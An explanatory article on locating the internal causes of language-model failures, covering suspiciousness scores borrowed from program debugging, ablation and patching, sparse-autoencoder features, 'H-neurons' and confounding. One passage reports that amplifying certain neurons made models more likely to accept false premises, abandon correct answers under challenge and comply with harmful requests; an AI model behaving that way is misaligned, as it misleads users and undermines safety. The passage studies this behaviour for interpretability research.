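# Finding the internal causes of model failures when successful outputs use the same components

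## What makes a failure hard to trace when successful outputs use the same components?

A language model is a neural network that continues text piece by piece, and its answers to questions are sometimes wrong. Failure localisation is the attempt to find which internal parts of the model caused a wrong answer. Developers can repair or monitor a part once they have identified it correctly, but a mistaken identification leads them to repair the wrong part.

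Recording which components were active during a failure may not reveal its cause, because most of them are also active when the model succeeds. The model uses the same components to parse a question, recall a fact and word an answer whether the answer is right or wrong, so a list of the active components in a failure can look just like the list for a success.

### The parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and uses these lists to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks the next token, and the model appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that an error in the output can therefore come from the splitting of text into tokens, the learned computation, the selection rule, or the model's own earlier tokens, which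 have become part of its input.

The learned computation happens in layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe how this works in transformers, the design behind most current language models. Every layer reads from and adds to a shared internal state, the residual stream, which holds one list of numbers for each token. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the state after layer *n* is a plain sum:

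state after layer *n* = initial state + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer *n*

Attention heads produce the attention output by moving information between token positions. At the word "it", for example, a head can bring in information from a noun several words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes one number from the current state and contributes to the stream in proportion to that number.

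Neurons make awkward units for explanation, because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in the internal state that correspond to a recognisable pattern. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the state as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

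state ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model with 12 layers and 768 numbers in the state at each token. The SAE used to describe that state has 24,576 features. A feature with a persuasive label is still only a candidate explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role.

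A *component* is a part of the model whose activity a researcher can record, such as a neuron, head, layer block or feature. An *activation* is the value a component takes at one token position. A head outputs a vector, so researchers often summarise its strength by the vector's length. A *run* is one prompt with its output and activations, and it counts as failed or successful according to the output.

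Every neuron and head in an ordinary transformer computes something at every token, so "active" has to mean "above some threshold". Zero is a natural threshold for SAE features, since most of them are exactly zero most of the time. For neurons and heads, the researcher has to choose a threshold, and that choice affects which components count as shared between failures and successes.

### The same problem in program debugging

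Programmers face the same difficulty when debugging ordinary software. *Fault Localization With Nearest Neighbor Queries* (Renieris and Reiss, 2003) starts with an easy case, a short program that classifies triangles, in which line 6 returns "isosceles" instead of "scalene". The program fails exactly when line 6 runs, so comparing the lines run in failing and passing tests immediately reveals the fault. Renieris and Reiss say this strategy fails for most programs and most faults, because a line's effect depends heavily on the context in which it runs.

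A failing run can execute the same lines of code as a successful one. *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, by Jones, Harrold and Stasko, gives the example of mid(), a program that should return the middle one of three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. Its line 7 assigns *y* where it should assign *x*. On the input 3, 3, 5, line 7 runs and the program correctly returns 3, because *x* and *y* are equal. On the input 2, 1, 3, the program executes the same lines but returns 1 instead of 2. Line 7 is at fault, since assigning *x* there makes the second test pass. Across all six tests in the example, no line runs only in the failing test.

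Jones and colleagues graded each line of code by how much of its activity falls in failing tests, an early form of suspiciousness score. *DeepFault* (2019) later proposed fault localisation for deep neural networks. The analogy between code and networks is useful but limited. A line of code either runs or doesn't, whereas a neuron is active to some degree on every run. A programmer can also look at a faulty line and see what it should have been, but no specification states what a neuron should have done. Techniques that find bugs in programs therefore still need to be tested on models.

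### What counts as a cause

If activity during a failure doesn't make a component a cause, something else has to. In interpretability research, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes, a "causal" method generally means one that intervenes. The corresponding definition is that a component is a cause of an outcome if changing its activation, while the rest stays fixed, changes the outcome or its probability. For a component *C* with activation *a* in the run at hand, and some alternative value *a′*:

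effect = P(failure, with *C* set to *a*) − P(failure, with *C* set to *a′*)

A positive effect means that the activation raised the chance of failure on this prompt. The effect is a difference in probabilities because the selection rule may pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. If a prompt fails in eight of ten attempts before the change and five of ten after it, the estimated effect is 0.3.

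*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes an intervention as setting the chosen variables and letting all the others follow from their own rules. When the intervention is on a model component, "the rest stays fixed" therefore applies to the prompt, the weights, the selection rule and everything the model computed before the component acted. The later layers recompute from the altered state, because freezing those layers too would block most of the routes by which the change could reach the output.

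A researcher also has to state the alternative value *a′*. Removing the component's contribution (ablation) can give a different result from copying in its activation from another run, such as a successful one (activation patching). Ablation tests what would have happened if the component had contributed nothing, while patching tests what would have happened if it had behaved as it did in the other run.

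The definition is also known to miss causes when a failure is overdetermined, meaning that either of two components would produce the wrong answer without the other's help. Changing either one alone leaves the failure in place, so the test identifies neither as a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that interventions will systematically miss such causes. Therefore, when changing one component has no effect, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the component isn't a cause.

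"The cause of the failure" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the cause of one wrong output or of a model's tendency to produce them. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) distinguishes actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, from type causality, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Explaining a single failed output means determining whether a particular activation made the difference in that run, with the prompt taken as given, while explaining a high failure rate means determining whether changing the component would lower the share of failures across a set of prompts.

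The answers can come apart. Imagine a component that tips the model into failure on 5 prompts out of 100 and saves it from failure on 15 others. It is a cause of each of those 5 failures. Yet removing it would raise the overall failure rate by ten percentage points. A developer who diagnosed one of the five correctly, and then deleted the component everywhere, would make the model worse. (General causality is also the better-understood notion. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers have yet to agree on one mathematical definition of actual causality.)

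### Four ways a component can go with failure

The easiest pattern to spot is a component that is active only in failures, like line 6 of the triangle program. Real models sometimes come close to this pattern. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had GPT-2 small fill in a missing name in 300 short sentences, one SAE feature was active in 42 of the 61 failed runs and in only 3 of the 239 successful ones. But even a split this clear doesn't show that the feature causes the failures. When they removed the feature's contribution on the prompts where it mattered most, accuracy did not recover.

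A component may be active in both successful and failed runs but more strongly in the failures, a difference that a yes-or-no record of activity misses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a related pattern in attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. One of their prompts pairs "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", then asks for the partner of "Bluesmobile". The intended answer is the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America", and the prompt is ambiguous because North Korea could be the missile's maker or its country. On such ambiguous prompts, the heads for the unwanted product-to-country task were more active than on clear prompts, and the heads for the intended task were less active.

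So a failure may involve too little of a useful component as well as too much of a harmful one. Yang and colleagues also have causal evidence that too little of a useful component contributes to failures. They replaced the intended-task heads' activations in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, and this repaired only some of the failures.

A failed run and a successful run can use the same components equally strongly but at different times. For example, the model might settle on an answer before retrieving the relevant fact in one run and after retrieving it in the other. A record that lists only the active components omits this difference. Cellier, Ducasse and colleagues (2025) note the same problem in debugging in *Data Mining-based Techniques*, where their table of executed line numbers omits the order of execution.

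A transformer's layers always run in the same sequence for a given token, so a head in layer 20 can never act before a head in layer 5 at that position. Order can still vary between runs in the token position at which a component first becomes active and, for a feature that researchers can recognise at several layers, in the layer where it first appears.

A failure is hardest to trace when a component is equally active in failures and successes, and at the same point in the order, but affects the output differently. This can happen with attention heads because a head can be equally active in two cases but produce different content. For one head that Yang and colleagues examined, the output decodes to words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and to words like "companies" when the task is to name a manufacturer. They were comparing tasks rather than failures with successes, but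 the example shows that knowing a head was active isn't enough to work out what it contributed.

A single SAE feature can't vary in this way, since it always adds the same direction to the state. Its effect on the model's answer can still differ between runs, because the rest of the state differs. Suppose a feature adds 2 points to the score of a wrong answer in two runs. In the first run, the right answer would otherwise lead by 5 points, so it still wins by 3. In the second, it would otherwise lead by only 1, so the wrong answer wins by 1.

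Something like this contest appears in actual models. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies the errors that models make when closing brackets in code. It separates components that reliably promote the correct token from unreliable ones, and attributes the errors to the unreliable components overshadowing the reliable ones. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test where the model had to choose among competing values. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal state as input, recovered the correct value from the final layer in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, where chance would give about 2%. This suggests the same pattern, since the correct information was often present when the output was wrong. It isn't a clear example, though, because the probe result doesn't show whether the components that carried the information were just as active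 in successful runs.

### Seven invented runs

In this invented example, a model answers factual questions using five components: Q reads the question, T marks a topic, L looks up a fact, K commits the model to an answer, and E writes it out. The model produces four correct outputs and three wrong ones. The arrows show the order in which the components become active across the token positions.

| Run | Output | Order of activity |
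|---|---|---|
| P1 | correct | Q → L → K → E |
| P2 | correct | Q → L → K → E |
| P3 | correct | Q → L → K → E |
| P4 | correct | Q → T → L → K → E |
| F1 | wrong | Q → T → K → L → E |
| F2 | wrong | Q → T → K → L → E |
| F3 | wrong | Q → K → L → E |

Q, L, K and E are active in all seven runs, so their presence can't separate the failures from the successes. T is active in only some runs, but its presence doesn't separate them either, because the model succeeds with T in P4 and fails without it in F3. F3 uses the same components as P1, and F1 and F2 use the same components as P4, so every failed run matches a successful one if we ignore the arrows.

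The arrows distinguish the correct runs from the wrong ones. The model looks up the fact (L) before committing to an answer (K) in every correct run, and after committing in every wrong one. This difference is a promising lead, but it is still only an association. For instance, an oddly worded question might cause both the early commitment and the wrong answer, in which case delaying K would not fix the failures.

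## What do correlational scores find inside a model?

Correlational localisation ranks components by how closely their activity goes with failure, without changing anything in the model. In its simplest form it needs only a record of which components were active in each run. That record yields four counts for each component:

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Component active | AF | AS |
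| Component inactive | NF | NS |

A suspiciousness score combines these counts into one number. Tarantula, the score that Jones and colleagues devised for lines of code, compares how often the component was active in failed runs with how often it was active in successful ones:

Tarantula = [AF / (AF + NF)] ÷ [AF / (AF + NF) + AS / (AS + NS)]

The result is 1 for a component that was active only in failures, 0 for one that was active only in successes, and 0.5 when the two shares are equal. Researchers also took two other scores from program debugging:

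Ochiai = AF / √[(AF + NF) × (AF + AS)]

D* = AFᵏ / (AS + NF)

Ochiai is high when the component was active in most failures and when most runs with it active failed. D* raises AF to a power *k*, chosen by the researcher, and divides the result by the number of successes with the component active plus the number of failures with it inactive.

### Scoring the invented runs

In the seven invented runs, the topic marker T was active in two of the three failures (F1 and F2) and in one of the four successes (P4). Its Tarantula score is therefore 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.25), or 0.727. The other four components were active in every run, so they have the same counts. The D* column uses *k* = 2.

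| Component | AF | NF | AS | NS | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 2.0 |
| Q, L, K and E (each) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.655 | 2.25 |

Tarantula and Ochiai rank T first, although its presence doesn't separate the failures from the successes. D* ranks the four shared components first because raising AF to a power favors components present in every failure. The order here depends on the exponent *k*. T would lead by 1.0 to 0.75 with *k* = 1 and trail by 4 to 6.75 with *k* = 3.

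None of the scores separates L and K, the fact lookup and the commitment to an answer, from Q and E. No other formula built on these four counts could do so either, since the counts are identical and leave out the order of K and L. (Scoring ordered pairs of components would keep it.)

For a component that is active in every run, Tarantula is always 0.5 and Ochiai is the square root of the failure rate, here √(3/7), so fixed cut-offs are risky. Farzandway and Ghassemi (2025), in *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models*, scored lines of code with Ochiai and treated only those above 0.5 as candidates for repair. The same cut-off would keep all five components in the invented example, and it keeps every always-active component whenever more than a quarter of the runs fail.

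### Scores for activations that vary in size

For neurons and attention heads, the four counts depend on the activation threshold, so the choice of threshold can greatly change the score. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally distributed with a mean of 0.9 in failed runs and 0.6 in successful ones, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the neuron counts as active in almost every run, and its Tarantula score is about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.75, its score is about 0.77.

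A standardised mean difference does not require a threshold. It is the average activation in failed runs minus the average in successful runs, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for this neuron. Dividing by the standard deviation lets us compare neurons whose activations are on different scales.

Another option is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a single neuron, this is the probability that the neuron is more active in a randomly chosen failed run than in a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, and the neuron above would have about 0.86. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ranked neurons this way for medical question answering. They treated an AUROC of 0.2 as equal to one of 0.8, because a neuron that is less active in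 failures is as informative as one that is more active.

These measures take one component at a time. A linear classifier uses many at once to predict whether a run will fail:

P(failure) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ)

Each *x* is a component's activation, each *w* is a weight learned from labelled runs, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. To get a short list of components, researchers add an L1 penalty, a term proportional to |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₘ|, to the training objective. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero. A positive weight means that more activity raises the predicted chance of failure, given all the other activations in the formula. A neuron with a high AUROC can therefore end up with a weight of zero if another neuron already supplies the same information.

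### DeepFault and what followed

*DeepFault* applied Tarantula, Ochiai and D* (with *k* = 3) to neurons in image classifiers. Three of the six networks recognised handwritten digits and had only 150 or 160 hidden neurons each, and the other three classified small colour photographs. The method counts a neuron as active when its output exceeds a preset threshold. It selects the neurons with the highest scores, breaking ties in favour of those closer to the output.

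The evaluation was indirect because nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty. The method took images that a network had classified correctly and altered their pixels slightly to increase the activations of the suspicious neurons. In one digit-classification network, accuracy on the altered images fell to 13% when the method targeted the ten most suspicious neurons, whichever of the three scores ranked them, compared with 87% when it targeted ten random neurons.

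The results on photographs were mixed. In one network, targeting ten neurons left accuracy at 20% with Tarantula and 16% with Ochiai, but at 90% with D*. D* therefore did no better than random selection, which left accuracy at 79%. Part of the reason may be the bias towards always-active components that D* showed in the invented runs. This bias grows with the failure rate, and the photograph networks failed on 24–30% of their test images, compared with 5% or less for the digit networks.

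Even the good results are weak evidence about causes. Changing the pixels affects many neurons besides the targets, and *DeepFault* found that the altered images often increased the activation of the next most suspicious neurons too. The experiment shows that a network tends to make mistakes on images that excite these neurons, but not that the neurons caused its mistakes on the original test images.

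Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, criticised *DeepFault* for its arbitrary threshold and for treating neurons in isolation. Their method first finds the neurons that contributed most to each decision, then scores those neurons and links the suspicious ones into pathways. They reported a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for *DeepFault*. But the rate for their pathways fell to 60.61% when they used a simpler technique to generate the test images. The rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the images activate the suspicious neurons, as well as on which neurons the score selected.

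Other fault localisation tools look for mistakes in how developers built or trained a network, such as an unsuitable learning rate. These tools are easier to check because the evaluator can know the right answer. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compared four of them and found that all fell well short of the best possible results. Their measured accuracy rose when the study also accepted alternative fixes, since a failure can have more than one valid repair.

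### H-neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used sparse classifiers to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but factually wrong answers. They studied six language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

They took their training questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept only questions that it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, 1,000 of each. This removed lucky guesses and occasional slips. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that stated the answer, and measured each neuron's contribution at every token:

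contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds ÷ length of the layer's whole MLP output

Lengths have no sign, so a neuron that pushes towards a wrong answer gets the same value as one that pushes equally hard against it.

The researchers averaged these contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They trained the classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct responses. A neuron that is active whenever the model states an answer would help little with this. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

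The selection wasn't purely correlational, because Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by suppressing the selected neurons and checking how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions. They did this to avoid selecting neurons that the model needed for other purposes.

The selected neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand, or about 35 of the 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma-3-4B. The next table gives the range of the classifier's accuracy across the six models at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones.

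| Test questions | H-neurons | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1–83.6% | 56.1–68.4% |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 63.3–71.5% | 53.0–59.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66.0–75.5% | 52.8–66.9% |
| NonExist (invented entities) | 43.1–96.7% | 50.6–80.9% |

H-neurons scored higher than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities, where H-neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. The results on NQ-Open and BioASQ are the most relevant to new data. They are useful but far from perfect, given that guessing would be right half the time.

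Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and ran the models again. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, drop a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The trend was steeper in the smaller models, and in some cases it reversed partway. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. This is causal evidence, but about a different behaviour from the one used to select the neurons. It doesn't show that suppressing the neurons would make factual answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression or amplification isn't enough for effective control.

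### The September 2026 investigation

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure with some changes on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict hallucination. In Gemma, classifiers using four to nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Their claim that the TriviaQA and BioASQ results exceed the original ones compares different measures. The original gap was the difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons, while the new one is the AUROC minus 0.5.

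Cavus and colleagues disputed that the procedure had located a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. An L1 penalty makes the selection partly arbitrary in this situation. When two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and small random variations in the data can determine which one it keeps.

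The selections were unstable, as this would predict. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection, two selections shared on average 45–69% of their combined neurons, depending on the dataset. When they used an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of choosing between them, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

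Vankadaru and colleagues found similar redundancy in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their highest-ranked neurons predicted hallucination better than random ones only in small groups, mainly below about 50 neurons. With 500 random neurons from a single layer, the AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.859, almost the same as the 0.767 to 0.863 of their best classifiers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues compared their selected neurons with an equally small number of random ones. That comparison shows that the selected neurons are unusually informative individually, but not that the information is confined to them. Vankadaru and colleagues also took their readings before the model began its answer, so the signal may partly reflect how hard the question was.

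The selected neurons also varied with the questions. Cavus and colleagues found that the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The classifiers transferred better than this overlap suggests, and the one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found much worse transfer between six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. The domains differed in task as well as subject (the finance questions, for example, asked for the sentiment of a sentence), so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the kind of knowledge.

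Cavus and colleagues say that their scaling experiments support the original causal claim, but suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons mainly caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen. They report that suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. These neurons may be shared components that are more active in failures but still of some use in successes. Alternatively, the intervention may have slightly damaged the model in general, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test for.

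Two other attempts to reduce hallucination through such neurons also failed. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons most associated with hallucination, which worked no better than steering random ones.

Selecting neurons more carefully, and for a narrower kind of failure, has given better results. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied the false references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produces from memory, treating errors in authors, titles, venues, years and identifiers as separate failures. They combined L1 and L2 penalties so that the classifier could keep correlated neurons together, and used stability selection, which favours neurons that recur across repeated selections. Suppressing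 the neurons they found improved the accuracy of the references, while removing random neurons didn't. Errors in different fields of a reference also had different internal signatures, as classifiers that detected errors in one field did little better than chance on the others.

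## Why can a high score point to the wrong component?

Suppressing the neurons that best predict hallucination has mostly failed to reduce it. A common reason for such results is confounding, where something in the prompt both raises a component's activity and makes the model fail. The activity then predicts failure even if the component has no effect on the answer.

### Confounding in GPT-2 small

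Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi encountered this problem with their 300 short prompts. In each one, one person gives something to another, as in "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with the recipient's name. The researchers averaged the activation of each of the 24,576 SAE features at the input to layer 8 over the last three tokens of the prompt. They then ranked the features by *d*, the standardised mean difference between failed and successful prompts.

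Feature 17,491, which was active in 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, came first with *d* = 2.93. Those counts would give it a Tarantula score of 0.98. It was one of 146 features that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing thousands of features at once, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The clue was that an automatic labelling tool had described the feature as a response to cryptographic keys. The feature was active on exactly the 45 prompts that contained "the keys", one of eight objects used in the sentences. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those prompts (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

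The feature therefore tells us that the prompt mentions keys and little else. Among the 45 prompts it was active in every failure and every success, so its Tarantula score there is 0.5, the value for no association. On the other 255 it was essentially silent, so it can't account for the remaining 19 failures. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would have an AUROC of 0.838, and the feature's own AUROC was 0.839. (Comparing only prompts with the same object would remove this confounder, which is the reason for matching failed runs with similar successes.)

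The feature could still be a cause. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the word "keys" activated a cryptography feature, which then interfered with the model's choice of name. If so, the word would cause the failure through the feature, and the feature's score would be just as high. They ran three controls to test this explanation.

In the first control, they subtracted the feature's contribution at every token position of the 45 prompts and ran the model again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards its level on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy clearly did not recover, but a change of one answer is too small to suggest that the feature was helping.

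The second control tested whether the SAE features were needed to predict failure. They weren't, since a classifier that used the top 100 features had an AUROC of 0.927, and one that used the 768 raw numbers in the model's state had 0.929. The features did make the signal easier to name.

For the third control, the researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds, each generating a different set of 300 prompts. The model failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts in every set. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. Three other features ranked first in the other four sets, and their *d* values in the original set were between 2.78 and 2.90. The top features therefore had nearly equal scores, and small changes in the prompts determined which one ranked first.

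The word also explains most of the other high scores. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the keys prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5, and the largest *d* fell to about 1.40. Significance is harder to reach with only 19 failures, but the sample size alone probably wouldn't halve the largest *d*.

### Features that respond to wording

The word "keys" was easy to spot because it was one of eight objects in a fixed template. In ordinary text, the wording that goes with a behaviour varies more and is harder to notice. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked features by the same standardised difference, but to separate written-out reasoning from ordinary web text rather than failures from successes.

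They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination, counting even small increases. In their three main models, 23–66% of the features had a large increase.

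Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that hadn't responded to inserted words. Gemini wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate each feature and paraphrased reasoning text to keep its meaning without activating the feature. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to phrasing would fail. Ma and colleagues also note that the model they studied might represent reasoning across many features, which their tests wouldn't detect.

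A simplified calculation shows why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might favour wording. Suppose the sparsity penalty reduces every feature's activation by 0.3 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. A recurring word such as "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, so it survives as 0.7. The reasoning differs from text to text, so a contribution of the same total length might be spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each, and the penalty then removes nearly all of it. An SAE can therefore keep the word but lose most of the reasoning that accompanies it.

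### Coincidental correctness

Confounding gives harmless components high scores. Harmful components can also score too low, because a faulty step doesn't always lead to a wrong output. Programmers call a run coincidentally correct when the faulty step happens but the output is still right.

In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) distinguish weak from strong coincidental correctness. In the weak form, the faulty code runs but causes no error, as when mid(), a program that finds the middle of three numbers, receives the input 3, 3, 5. This test alone lowers the faulty line's Tarantula score from 1.0 to 0.833.

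In the strong form, the faulty code produces a wrong value, but a later step hides the error. For example, a program that computes 4 instead of 5 still gives the right output if it then checks only whether the result is greater than 2. Abou Assi and colleagues added checks to code containing 395 real Java bugs to measure how often this happens. For every failing test, they found about 38 passing tests with the strong form and about 60 with the weak form.

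Those figures are for programs, but a language model also has a step that hides errors. Choosing the highest-scoring token discards the size of its lead. If a feature adds 2 points to a wrong answer's score but the right answer still scores higher, the run counts as a success and lowers the feature's suspiciousness score.

This can rank a harmful feature below a harmless one. In a set of 60 failures and 240 successes, for example, a harmful feature might be active in all 60 failures but also in 100 successes where the right answer had a comfortable lead, which gives it a Tarantula score of 0.71. A harmless feature that responds to some wording common in difficult questions might be active in 50 failures and 20 successes, which gives it a score of 0.91. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) gives a similar example from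 a program, where a correct condition scores higher than the faulty one. It proposes identifying the coincidentally correct tests and counting them as failures.

That remedy is hard to apply to models. Abou Assi and colleagues could recognise such tests because they knew where each bug was and how the developers had fixed it, but nobody has a corrected version of a language model to compare with. The ten-attempt filter that Gao and colleagues used for H-neurons doesn't solve the problem either, because a harmful neuron can be active in all ten attempts and be outweighed each time. It is better to record how far the right answer leads than whether it won. The 2 points then count whichever answer wins, although a confounder can still distort the comparison.

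### Redundant components

Redundancy could explain why removing feature 17,491 didn't restore GPT-2 small's accuracy. The next nine features in the ranking had *d* values between 2.66 and 2.90. A classifier that used all ten had an AUROC of 0.837, no better than feature 17,491 alone, so the other nine apparently carried the same information about the word "keys". If several of these features can each disrupt the choice of name, removing only one won't repair the failures.

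The error may also have started in earlier layers. The researchers intervened on the state at the input to layer 8, and by then the model might already have used the word in a way that led to the wrong name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention both possibilities and don't choose between them. Their result rules out the idea that this one feature at this layer was keeping the model from the right answer, but the group of features active on the same prompts could still be responsible.

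They call the feature "a correlate, not a sufficient cause", but removing a component tests whether it is necessary. To test whether the feature is sufficient, they would have to add its activity on prompts that the model gets right and check whether the model starts to fail.

Removing features as a group is one way to deal with redundancy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) did this for features involved in working out a task from examples in the prompt. On questions the model had answered correctly, removing nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on one task. Removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This comparison is important because removing any large group of features might damage the model. The result shows that the nine features matter together, but it doesn't show which of them matter or how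 much each would do alone.

Single features can have very small effects even when they mark relevant information. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features one at a time in an image classifier. Suppressing a feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and suppressing it just where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. The study concluded that the classifier spreads its evidence over several features and locations. Ablating one feature at a time could therefore miss a cause, and the same could be true in a language model.

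### Failures that need two components together

Some failures occur only when two components are active together, such as when one retrieves an outdated fact and another suppresses the model's uncertainty about it. Each component may be harmless alone and therefore active in many successes, so a score that treats them separately underestimates how much each contributes to the failure.

The table compares three invented rules for when a model fails. Components A and B are active independently, each in half of 100 runs, so both are active in 25 runs, only A in 25, only B in 25 and neither in 25.

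| The model fails when | Tarantula score of A | Failures with A active that removing A would repair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active | 0.75 | 25 of 25 |
| at least one is active | 1.0 | 25 of 50 |
| exactly one is active | 0.5 | 25 of 25 |

A scores highest under the rule where removing it is least effective, because B often causes the failure anyway. Under the last rule, A's score equals that of an irrelevant component, yet removing A repairs every failure in which it is active. So the score doesn't reliably predict the effect of an intervention, even in this example, where nothing confounds the comparison and no other component affects the outcome.

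Scoring pairs would reveal the first and last rules, but 24,576 features form about 302 million pairs. With so many, some will match the failures by chance. There are too many larger combinations to score.

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in programs in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*. They define a cause as a smallest set of code elements whose joint change alters the outcome, and divide responsibility equally among its members. An element that can change the outcome alone has a responsibility of 1, and one that needs two others to change with it has 1/3. Nobody can test every combination, so they test a sample. A sampled change that alters the failure establishes a causal link, but if none does, a larger, untested combination might still alter it.

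### Failed and successful runs with identical records

A score can't distinguish a faulty component from a sound one when failed and successful runs leave the same record. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study program bugs of this kind in *SEMLOC*. Their example is a softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The function should subtract the largest number from every number in the list before exponentiating, to keep the results small, but the faulty line adds it instead.

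Adding the same amount to every number doesn't change the probabilities, so the function is still correct for 0 and 1. For 1,000 and 1,001, the exponentials are too large for the computer to represent, and the output is meaningless. All four tests in the example run the same lines in the same order, so every line that runs gets the same suspiciousness score, and comparing the order of execution wouldn't help either. The two passing tests are coincidentally correct, because they also run the faulty line.

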